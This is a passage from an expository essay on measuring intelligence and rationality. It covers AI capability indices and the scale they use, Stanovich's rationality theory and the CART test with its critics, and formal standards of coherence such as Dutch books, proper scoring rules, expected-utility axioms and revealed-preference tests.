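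Some uses of a general score avoid this problem. A regulator can compare two models' capabilities on a particular set of benchmarks without needing a population of models. But a finding that one factor explains 66% or 90% of the variance applies only to the models tested, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for the next collection.

### Equal steps on the scale

On an interval scale, such as a thermometer's, equal differences represent equal amounts, which is not true of a ranking such as Binet's. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

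The data can't establish this. Suppose someone replaces every capability C in Epoch's equation with c = e^C, where e is about 2.718, and every difficulty D with d = e^D. The equation then becomes

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

and predicts exactly the same scores. On the original scale, two steps of one unit are equal. On the new scale, each step multiplies capability by 2.718, so the second step adds 2.718 times as much as the first. No benchmark result could favour one scale over the other, because both fit every result equally well.

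The choice of scale affects conclusions about the pace of progress, because steady gains in index points can correspond to accelerating gains in hours. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model can complete about half the time. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of this time horizon. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of one hour at 130 points would reach about four hours at 140 and 16 hours at 150.

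One reply is that the index agrees with a measure outside the benchmarks, the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that, in a linear fit, their capability estimates account for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Equal steps on the index therefore correspond roughly to equal numbers of doublings, which makes the scale convenient. But people still have to decide whether a doubling from one hour to two is worth as much as one from a week to two weeks, and that depends on what they want the model to do. Rankings avoid this problem because they are the same whether the scale counts doublings or hours.

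### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. In their view, intelligence testing combines three assumptions, and evaluators need only the first. That is generality, the aim of building systems that do well on many tasks. The other two are stability, the belief that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and realism, the belief that intelligence is a real property that explains success on those tasks.

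They define generality as expected performance over a range of tasks:

generality of M = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how likely each task is to come up. If summarising makes up half of the tasks and translating and coding a quarter each, a model that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on them, respectively, has a generality of 0.65. Calculating this doesn't require an explanation of why the model succeeds.

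To show that realism is unnecessary, Dhar and colleagues imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that a general "athletic intelligence" underlies all three, and fails because the sports make conflicting demands. The example doesn't prove much, because Dhar and colleagues define realism in a way that allows the underlying property to consist of several numbers, and one number for each sport would be enough to describe any robot's performance. They also argue, more practically, that models that score higher on ARC don't always do better on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. This is a problem for anyone who treats ARC scores as a guide to usefulness, though users' preferences are not the only standard of a good answer.

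Two models with the same average can also fail in different places, one only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also measure how success declines as tasks get harder, based on earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and others. A model whose successes are concentrated among the easier tasks, followed by a clean decline, counts as more general than one whose successes are scattered.

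An evaluator using that measure would also have to report how difficult a task each model can handle, because a weaker model can score higher than a stronger one. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 2. The formula gives the weaker model a generality of about 3.5 and the stronger one about 1.2, because the weaker model's successes cover a narrower range of difficulty.

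The average over tasks has the same structure as Legg and Hutter's formula, with Q in place of the complexity-based weights. Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to draw a diverse and representative sample of tasks, and to update it as people find new uses for AI. This is a sensible way to measure usefulness, but someone still has to decide whose tasks count, as with definitions of AGI.

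## Rationality as something intelligence tests leave out

Stanovich and West believe that intelligence tests leave out part of thinking itself, including how people weigh evidence, judge probabilities and make decisions. Critics usually fault the tests for omitting empathy, morality, motivation or social skill, which Stanovich and West think wrongly implies that the tests cover thinking adequately. Their case builds on research that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s, using short problems that bring out systematic errors of judgement.

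### The bat and the ball

Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. If the price of the bat is $1.00 higher than the price of the ball, what did the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball costs b, the bat costs b + 1.00, and 2b + 1.00 = 1.10. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

This is one of three problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Another asks how long 100 machines would need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but the number 100 comes to mind at once. Frederick gave the test to students at several American universities. Those at MIT did best, but fewer than half of them got all three right.

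Nearly all of these students could have solved the equation for the ball, so Stanovich and West see the error as a failure to use an ability the students had. Scores on the test correlate moderately with intelligence, but some highly intelligent people still make the error.

In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) found that the test predicted performance on other problems like Kahneman and Tversky's, even after controlling for intelligence. They think this is because the test measures the tendency to settle for the first answer that comes to mind, which intelligence tests do not measure.

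But all three problems are also arithmetic problems. In *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020) compared the test with a numeracy test whose questions contain no tempting wrong answer, and found that largely the same traits explained scores on both. Other researchers scored reflection and calculation separately, counting any answer except the tempting one, right or wrong, as a sign of reflection. They found that skill with numbers predicted good decisions and that reflection did not improve the prediction. A low score may therefore come from haste or from weak arithmetic.

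### Three levels of mind

Stanovich explains such errors by dividing the mind into three levels. One of these, the autonomous mind, covers whatever happens without deliberate control, such as emotional reactions, habits and thoroughly practised skills. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview with the newsletter Beautiful Minds, he says its defining feature is that the right trigger is enough to set it off. Seeing $1.10 next to $1.00, for example, triggers the answer "10 cents". He adds that the great majority of these automatic responses are rational.

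The algorithmic mind is the capacity for deliberate computation. It depends on what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means thinking about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. A child who pretends a banana is a telephone does this, and so does an adult who supposes that the ball costs 10 cents and works out what would follow. Decoupling takes effort, and Stanovich conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence mainly measure how well a person can sustain decoupling.

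The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions, such as a tendency to check an answer before giving it or to look for evidence against one's own opinion. These determine whether people use their cognitive capacity. To solve the bat-and-ball problem, someone who first thinks of 10 cents must be inclined to doubt that answer and able to set it aside and calculate.

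According to Stanovich, intelligence tests measure only the algorithmic level because of their design. The instructions remove ambiguity, examinees know that they should try hard, and the questions seldom contain a tempting wrong answer. People therefore rarely have to decide for themselves what the problem is or how long to think about it. They do have to make these decisions outside the test, where they may also meet advertisers and swindlers who profit from their first reactions.

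The division is less clear in practice. A vocabulary test measures knowledge, though not knowledge of logic or probability, and a person who gives up easily will do badly on any long test. But the division still identifies a real difference between what people can do when an examiner tells them to think and what they do unprompted.

### Where errors come from

Stanovich attributes many errors to miserly processing, the tendency to think no harder than seems necessary. Some people give the first answer that occurs to them, some begin to question it but give up, and others think about the problem only in the easiest way. Suppose that Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and nobody has said whether Anne is. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, but most people say it's impossible to tell. If Anne is married, she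 is looking at George, who is not. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Anyone who works through both possibilities will find the answer.

Other errors come from missing mindware, the learned rules and strategies that good reasoning requires. Someone who answers 95% to the medical test question may have thought hard but never learned how base rates work. People who have practised a rule enough may not need to deliberate at all. Valerie Thompson and colleagues found in 2018 that people with higher ability scores were more likely to give correct answers intuitively.

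Mindware can also lead people to irrational beliefs or actions, as astrology and many conspiracy theories do. Stanovich calls such mindware contaminated. He doubts that teaching helps much, because believers have learned too much of the wrong thing, and a lesson in probability won't remove it. He thinks some of these beliefs spread because they resist contrary evidence, whether or not they are true or help the people who hold them.

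Rationality and intelligence are still related under this theory. Setting aside a tempting answer takes algorithmic capacity, and intelligent people probably acquire useful mindware more easily. Scattered Thoughts, a blog with detailed notes on Stanovich's work, concludes that his account implies that any test of rationality will correlate strongly with IQ.

### Dysrationalia

In 1993 Stanovich proposed the term dysrationalia for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence, and classed it as a learning disability. One of his examples was a pair of former schoolteachers in Illinois who took their children out of the local school because its history lessons covered the Holocaust, which they believed was a myth. He also cited a survey of a Canadian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, in which 44% of members believed in astrology and 56% in visitors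 from other planets. The survey shows that people with high IQs can hold such beliefs, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they are less likely to.

The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that Stanovich had no theory of what causes dysrationality and no way to measure it. He also feared that people would apply the label to anyone whose beliefs they rejected. He thought Stanovich had already done this to believers in astrology and alien visits, since nobody had conclusively disproved either. Stanovich replied that he was judging how people arrived at their beliefs, not the beliefs themselves, and that people could misuse the concept of intelligence in the same way.

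Stanovich has the stronger argument about astrology, because a belief needs supporting evidence, not just a lack of disproof. But Sternberg's worry applies to any test that infers bad reasoning from a person's opinions, and Stanovich now acknowledges a version of it. In the Beautiful Minds interview, he criticises psychologists for treating belief in conspiracies as a disorder, because real conspiracies occur regularly and some suspicion is rational.

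### The CART

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published their answer to the problem of measurement in 2016 in a book, *The Rationality Quotient*. Their Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART, takes up to three hours and has 20 subtests:

| Area | Subtests | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic and scientific reasoning | 2 | Using base rates; looking for evidence that could disprove a rule |
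| Miserly processing, tested directly | 4 | Bat-and-ball problems; judging logic when the conclusion is hard to believe |
| Miserly processing, tested indirectly | 6 | Framing, anchoring, overconfidence, impatience |
| Knowledge | 4 | Common risks, personal finance |
| Contaminated mindware | 4 | Superstition, conspiracy beliefs |

Framing is the effect of describing the same choice in different words, and anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The overconfidence subtest compares people's average confidence with how often they are right. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

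The CART also includes questionnaires on four thinking dispositions: actively open-minded thinking, deliberative thinking, concern for the future and sensitivity to one's own emotions. These don't count towards the total score, Stanovich told Visser (*Interview with Keith Stanovich*, 2016). Having more of a disposition isn't always better, since a person can deliberate for too long. According to Scattered Thoughts, answers about open-mindedness predicted people's total scores better than their results on the SAT, the American university admissions test. Participants reported their own SAT results, though, and any errors would weaken the comparison.

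Makay (2019), in *Book Review*, describes the CART as a prototype and notes that the subtests on finance and risk depend on where a person lives. Many psychologists also dispute whether some of the answers Stanovich counts as errors are errors. Scattered Thoughts argues that the test is supposed to show how people usually think, but anyone who has studied the subject can see which rule a question calls for. Applying Bayes' rule to an obvious Bayes problem doesn't show that someone would notice the need for it at work.

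### How the parts relate to intelligence

Different parts of the CART have very different correlations with cognitive ability. The table gives the figures that Stanovich reports in the Beautiful Minds interview, with the shared variance calculated from them:

| Component | Correlation with ability | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, numeracy, judging logic despite one's beliefs | 0.45–0.55 | 20–30% |
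| Avoiding framing, anchoring and overconfidence; evaluating arguments | 0.25–0.35 | 6–12% |
| Consistent preferences; patience about rewards | Fairly low | – |
| Avoiding myside bias (separate studies) | About 0 | About 0 |

The skills closest to the usual meaning of rationality correlate most strongly with intelligence. In *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of their 2016 book, Stanovich, West and Toplak keep probabilistic and scientific reasoning in a shorter version of the CART because both are central to most definitions of rational thinking. The skills that intelligence tests miss most are therefore not those most people would put first on a rationality test.

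The figures are also higher than those in Stanovich and West's earlier work. In 2014 they put the correlation between intelligence and tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. They also based part of their case on experiments in which each person saw only one version of a problem. In a typical framing experiment, half of the participants read that a treatment will save 200 people out of 600, and the other half read that 400 will die. In such experiments, framing affects people with high and low ability scores about equally. When everyone sees both versions, people with higher scores are more likely to notice that the versions are equivalent and answer consistently, which raises the correlation. Both designs are valid, but in ordinary life people usually hear only one description of a choice, so the single-version experiments may be the better guide to how much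 intelligence protects them from framing effects.

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's own side. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash. About 78% of those who read that the car was German wanted the United States to ban it. Other students read that it was a Ford and that Germany was considering a ban, and only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among students with higher SAT scores as among the rest.

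One CART subtest addresses myside bias by having people rate arguments about issues they have already given their opinions on, although Makay lists this bias among the test's omissions. Scores on evaluating arguments correlate moderately with ability, so the subtest probably measures skill at judging arguments as well as bias.

The zero correlation between intelligence and myside bias supports Stanovich's case less than it seems to. He reports that people who show strong myside bias on one topic often show little on another, and concludes that the bias depends more on the belief than on the person. If so, there is hardly any stable trait for intelligence to correlate with. Intelligence tests do leave out myside bias, but a test that gave each person a single score for it would not measure much.

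### Ritchie's objection

Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, found evidence in the book's own results against its main claim that intelligence tests ignore rationality. Total scores on the CART, the book's three-hour rationality test, correlated at 0.695 with a short set of tests on analogies, antonyms and word knowledge. Ritchie argued that this claim is hard to maintain if three brief verbal tests can predict CART scores this well.

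He overstates the overlap when he writes that the CART shares "over two thirds" of its variance with the ability tests. He then writes that they explain nearly 50% of it, which is right, since the correlation of 0.695 squared is about 48%. Two thirds would require a correlation of about 0.82.

Even with a correlation of 0.695, some intelligent people can reason badly. If scores follow the usual bell-shaped curve, about one in six people with an ability score equivalent to an IQ of 115 would score below average on the CART, some of them only because of measurement error. At an IQ of 130, the proportion falls to about 3%. Stanovich, West and Toplak point out that reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, yet teachers find it useful to identify intelligent children who read poorly.

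The shorter CART correlated with ability at only 0.50. Its questions can't explain much of the difference, because scores on the two versions correlate at 0.97. The difference more likely comes from the people tested. The 0.50 comes from 372 university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's and who reported their own SAT results. The people who took the short ability tests came from an online sample of 397.

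How can the total correlate at 0.695 when so many of the parts correlate at 0.35 or less? Adding up many scores cancels out much of what is peculiar to each. Suppose that 20 subtests each correlate at 0.30 with ability and at 0.15 with one another. The correlation between their total and ability is then

20 × 0.30 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15) ≈ 0.68

These are invented figures, but they show that Stanovich's claim about the parts and Ritchie's claim about the total can both be true.

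Ritchie's other objection is about incremental validity, or how much the CART predicts beyond what an intelligence test does. Stanovich, West and Toplak say in their preface that they are not concerned with this. Ritchie finds that baffling in a book about what existing tests miss, and warns of the jangle fallacy, which is mistaking an old construct for a new one because it has a new name. He still thinks the CART is a service to the field and that research on rationality should continue.

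### Rationality as an index

In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich later called the total score one of his greatest regrets, because it suggested that rationality is a single underlying quality like g. He now describes rationality as a formative construct, meaning that its components define it. He compares it to life stress, which researchers define by events such as divorce, illness and losing a job. These events add to a person's stress, but nobody expects someone who gets divorced to lose their job as well. Likewise, learning Bayes' rule shouldn't make a person more patient about money. Stanovich therefore sees no reason to look for a general factor of rationality.

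This answers part of Ritchie's criticism, that the book barely examined whether the subtests share a general factor, because an index doesn't need one. It also explains why a total score can mislead. Two people with the same total might need different help, one with probability and the other with overconfidence.

Calling rationality formative doesn't answer the rest of the objection, because an index can correlate with something else even if its parts have little in common. If an index of living standards correlated almost perfectly with average income, economists could use income instead, even though the index was formative. The CART's correlation of 0.695 with intelligence is well below that, but the formative label doesn't reduce it. The contrast with g is also open to dispute, because Kovacs and Conway argue that g is formative too.

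Giving up the total score means asking Ritchie's second question about each component, for instance whether overconfidence predicts an investor's losses better than IQ does. Stanovich's argument about constructs can't settle such questions, which require data on what happens to people.

Incremental validity isn't always necessary, however. If a hospital wants to know whether its doctors can interpret test results, it should ask them to interpret some, even if an IQ test would predict their answers fairly well. The hospital cares about the skill itself, and a direct test will also identify the intelligent doctors who lack it. Ritchie's demand is strongest when someone claims that a rationality score measures something general about a person.

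Stanovich's current view also makes dysrationalia harder to define. If rationality is a set of loosely related skills, a person can reason well about probability and still be reckless with money, and it isn't clear how many weaknesses should count as a disability.

### Looking for a common factor

When the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman interviewed Stanovich for *Beautiful Minds*, he said he had found a very strong correlation between a general factor of intelligence and a general factor of rationality in his own analyses. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) examined this relationship in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. They gave 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the Atlanta area ten tests of reasoning, working memory and attention, and four tests of rationality.

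One rationality test asked which of two statements about a person was more likely. For example, participants read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and chose between the statement that she is a bank teller and the statement that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. Another test paired a description of a person with a conflicting base rate, such as a sample of 996 women and 4 men. A third asked which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule was false. The fourth used problems like the medical test question.

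On the fourth test, people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the correct ones. Burgoyne and colleagues note that some of the problems left out the rate of false positives or stated it confusingly. They excluded this test from the main analysis because a factor that linked better scores on the other tests to worse answers on this one would be hard to interpret. Excluding it was reasonable, but it also made a common factor easier to find.

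The other three tests did share a factor, which correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence, so the two had 29% of their variance in common. This correlation is between estimated factors, with random error removed. Ritchie had predicted that this kind of method, with a fuller set of ability tests, would show an overlap of more than 50%. The overlap was smaller than that, although three tests cover far less than the CART's 20 tests do.

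Burgoyne and colleagues then asked whether the rationality tests had anything in common besides intelligence. They fitted a general factor to all 13 remaining tests and a second factor to the rationality tests alone. The loadings on the second factor were 0.73 for the Linda problems, 0.48 for the base-rate problems and 0.27 for the cards. This is evidence that intelligence doesn't fully explain why the rationality tests correlate. But the two tests with the highest loadings have almost the same format, in which participants read a description and choose the more likely of two statements. The second factor could therefore reflect susceptibility to vivid descriptions rather than general rationality.

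The base-rate problems have another weakness. In one, the description fits a wealthy single man on Wall Street so well that it could cancel out an opposing base rate of more than 300 to 1. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

In two studies, Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found some evidence for a weak common factor. Numeracy and actively open-minded thinking explained most of its variance, 61% in one study and 75% in the other. Many intelligence tests already include numeracy but not open-mindedness, so the finding gives some support to Stanovich's idea of a reflective mind.

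Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are. Ceschi and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensions of Decision Making*, note that some studies find one and others two, with different interpretations each time, and that most used only a few tasks. They suspect that the results reflect researchers' theories more than the evidence. Stanovich would expect this disagreement, because the factors in a set of loosely related skills depend on which skills a researcher tests.

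### Consequences in life

The best evidence that rationality tests measure something intelligence tests leave out comes from a different battery. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a set of seven decision-making tasks for adults, covering skills such as resisting framing effects and avoiding overconfidence. They also asked participants about bad outcomes that better decisions might have prevented, from losing their keys to going bankrupt. Burgoyne and colleagues report that total scores on the tasks correlated at 0.61 with a test of fluid intelligence. Even so, people with low scores on the tasks had experienced more of the bad outcomes than others with the same fluid intelligence.

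Related studies had similar findings. In 2005 Parker and Fischhoff found that adolescents who did badly on similar tasks were more likely to be delinquent. In 2015 Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff looked at individual outcomes in adults and found that some, including bankruptcy, were more common in people with low scores.

These results address the question that Stanovich, West and Toplak set aside in their work on the CART, and they suggest Ritchie's challenge can be met. They don't prove that poor reasoning caused the outcomes. People can go bankrupt because they fall ill, and poverty may affect both decisions and test scores. The adults in the 2007 study also reported on their own pasts, and someone who answers carefully may remember more mistakes or admit to fewer.

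Measurement error can also make a rationality test appear to add something beyond intelligence when it does not. Suppose that two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.7, and that this ability correlates at 0.5 with good outcomes in life. One test alone would account for 17.5% of the variance in outcomes, and both together for 20.6%. The second test adds about three percentage points, even though it measures nothing new, because combining two noisy measures reduces the error. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to measure intelligence with many tests and correct for the remaining error, as Burgoyne and colleagues did, and then follow the participants for several years.

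## Formal standards of rational belief and choice

An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, and the evidence that rationality tests add something to IQ also comes from comparing people. Decision theory, the mathematical study of belief and choice, sets conditions that one respondent's answers must jointly meet. A tester can therefore score the respondent by checking the answers for contradictions, without knowing how anyone else did and often without knowing the right answers.

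### Betting on the weather

Suppose a system gives a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 0.5 chance of no rain. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. An evaluator can detect this error without knowing whether it rains.

We can measure the size of the mistake with bets. One ticket pays $1 if it rains, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. If the system treats its stated probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 70 cents for the first ticket and 50 cents for the second. The pair costs $1.20 but pays exactly $1 whatever the weather, so the opponent who sold the tickets gains 20 cents. The stakes total $2, so the opponent's guaranteed gain is 0.10 per unit staked.

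A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the 1920s, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. De Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. He proved that degrees of belief are coherent if and only if they satisfy the axioms of probability. Every probability must lie between 0 and 1, anything certain must have a probability of 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them happens must be the sum of their probabilities.

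Some incoherence is harder to spot. Suppose the system gives rain a probability of 0.6, strong wind 0.6, and both together 0.1. Any two of these numbers look reasonable together, but the probabilities of rain and wind add up to 1.2, so the probability of both must be at least 0.2. An opponent can sell the system a rain ticket and a wind ticket for 60 cents each, each paying $1 if its event happens, and buy from it for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if both happen. The system loses 10 cents if one or both of the events happen, and $1.10 if neither does. A tester can check many related events at once by using linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution within a set of linear limits, to search for the most profitable set of bets.

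The model that answered 95% to the medical test question was not only wrong but also incoherent in this sense. No coherent set of probabilities includes both the figures in that question and a 95% chance that someone who tests positive is ill.

Incoherent beliefs need not cost anyone money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, a person can refuse to bet, or may never meet an opponent clever enough to exploit them. A careless opponent might even buy both weather tickets from the system, paying $1.20 for a pair worth $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this possibility to build a mirror-image argument for incoherence. He also showed how to repair the original argument by letting agents accept bets that are better than fair. Someone who coherently believes that rain is 60% likely would also sell the tickets for 70 and 50 cents. Coherent people can therefore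 take the same sure gains while avoiding the sure losses.

In mathematics, the usual reading of the axioms gives a true theorem a probability of 1, even if nobody has proved it. Anyone who is only 50% confident in it is open to a sure loss, even though 50% may be the most sensible answer on the available evidence. Coherence is a fair demand only when the respondent could reasonably work out how the events are related, as with rain and no rain.

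### Calibration and accuracy

A coherent system can still be badly wrong. A system that gives a 99% chance of snow in the Sahara tomorrow and a 1% chance of no snow passes de Finetti's test, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. A tester has to wait for the outcomes to find out whether the system's beliefs are accurate.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the respondent is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Accuracy is how close each forecast comes to what happened. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)²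 = 0.49 if it stays dry.

A better-calibrated forecaster can be less accurate. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster says 30% every day. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones, and his average Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). Another says 90% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones. She is not perfectly calibrated, since it rained every time she said 90%, but her average score is 0.01, and her forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

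A forecaster can also be calibrated and incoherent. For example, he might give rain a 70% chance and dry weather a 50% chance on each of ten days. If it rains on seven of them, his 70% forecasts are calibrated, but his 50% forecasts come true only three times out of ten. If he also gives a 50% chance to each of ten unrelated events and seven of them happen, his 50% forecasts come true 10 times out of 20. He is then perfectly calibrated, although an opponent could have made a Dutch book against him on any of the ten days.

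The Brier score rewards honesty by penalizing a forecast by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes that an event is 60% likely. Her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if she says 60%, and 0.2425 if she exaggerates and says 65%. A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's actual belief gives the lowest expected penalty. A rule that used the plain distance would not be proper, because the same exaggeration would lower her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Training a system on that rule would teach it to overstate its confidence.

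Proper scoring rules also give a reason to be coherent that doesn't involve gambling. De Finetti had a second definition of coherence, as *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains, under which forecasts are coherent if no rival set is certain to get a better Brier score. Take the forecasts of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, and compare them with 0.6 and 0.4:

| | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
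|---|---|---|
| Total penalty if it rains | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| Total penalty if it doesn't | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair is better by 0.02 in either case. Predd and colleagues prove that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast scores worse than some coherent forecast whatever happens, and no coherent forecast can be beaten in this way. An incoherent system is therefore certain to lose some accuracy, and a tester can establish this before knowing any outcome. But a coherent forecaster can still do worse than an incoherent one. If it rains, the coherent forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 incur a penalty of 1.28, nearly four times that of the incoherent 0.7 and 0.5.

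### Four axioms for choice

A tester can eventually check a model's beliefs by comparing its forecasts with the facts, but there is often no right answer to compare its choices with. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, observe that when two goals conflict, such as higher returns and lower risk, no choice is correct in the abstract. They argue that a model can reason well and still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference. The tester can still check whether the model's choices are consistent with each other.

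The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the four best-known conditions in the 1940s. Ordinary people seem to break all of them.

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A student who can't choose between medicine and music may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in medicine would lead her to choose it, but often it doesn't.

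Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A shopper may prefer a $450 phone to a $400 one because the better camera is worth the extra $50, and prefer a $500 phone to the $450 one for the same reason. He violates transitivity if he then decides that the $500 phone isn't worth $100 more than the $400 one.

The continuity axiom rules out infinitely large differences in value. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Parents state a preference that violates this axiom when they say that no amount of money would make them accept even the smallest risk to their child's life, but many of them accept a small risk in practice when they drive the child across town to save money on shoes.

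Independence means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not reverse the preference between them. Suppose someone prefers a laptop to a trip to Iceland. If a coin toss will give her a trip to Ecuador on heads, she should still prefer the laptop to the Iceland trip as the prize for tails. But she may prefer Iceland, because she would then be sure of a trip and could book time off work before the toss.

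A comment under the forum post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* argues that the choice in a case like this one doesn't violate the axiom. Waiting to learn whether you will travel at all is different from waiting to learn where, so the two coin tosses don't have the same outcomes. This is reasonable, but if any difference in circumstances makes two outcomes distinct, no choice can violate independence. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which differences count.

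Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can have a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = Σ (probability of an outcome × utility of that outcome)

The axioms also show how utilities get their numbers. The best outcome, here the trip to Ecuador, is assigned a utility of 1, and the worst, getting nothing, a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of the trip is exactly as good as having the laptop for certain. If that chance is 60%, the laptop's utility is 0.6. By independence, the laptop and the 60% chance of the trip can replace each other in any larger gamble. A 50% chance of the laptop is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the agent should prefer it to a 25% chance of the trip, which is worth 0.25.

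The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, and it puts no limit on what the agent may want. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, so the numbers can't show that one agent wants a laptop more than another does. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must obey all four axioms.

In this theorem, the probabilities are given in advance, like the odds of a fair coin. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents who rely on their own degrees of belief. His axioms apply to preferences between all conceivable options, but a tester can ask about only a few. The tester can detect a violation of transitivity from a handful of answers, but cannot detect a violation of continuity from any finite number.

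### Reading preferences from purchases

Economists can apply the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) to a limited number of choices. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say she has revealed a preference for the first. The preference is strict if the other bundle was cheaper, since she could have bought it and had money left for more. GARP forbids these preferences from forming a cycle if at least one of them is strict.

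Here is an agent that spends 10 on coffee and tea at two different sets of prices:

| Prices (coffee, tea) | Bundle bought (coffees, teas) | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

The agent bought two coffees and four teas when it could have had four coffees and two teas for 8. After the prices changed, it bought four coffees and two teas, although the first bundle would have cost less. Both times, it bought more of the more expensive drink. Each choice reveals a strict preference for the bundle the agent rejected in the other, so the choices violate GARP.

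Suppose the agent had bought (6, 2) at the first prices and (2, 6) at the second. Each bundle still costs 10 at the prices the agent paid, but 14 at the other prices. The agent couldn't have afforded the other bundle either time, so these purchases reveal no contradiction.

Anyone who maximises utility must satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, then some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, therefore call GARP the only consequence of utility maximisation. The theorem assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, any purchases would be consistent with utility maximisation, because an agent who was indifferent to everything could have made them.

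Afriat's method looks for two numbers for each purchase, a utility u and a positive number λ, which represents how much utility an extra unit of money would bring at that point. For any two purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at those prices)

For the coffee and tea, the two conditions are u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ(1) − 2λ(2), which is impossible if both λs are positive. No utility function can explain these purchases. A computer can quickly run the same check on hundreds of purchases.

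### How bad is a violation?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and anyone who makes enough choices will probably fail it at some point. Afriat therefore proposed the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which measures how far a set of purchases is from passing. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) describes it as the most common approach in applied work.

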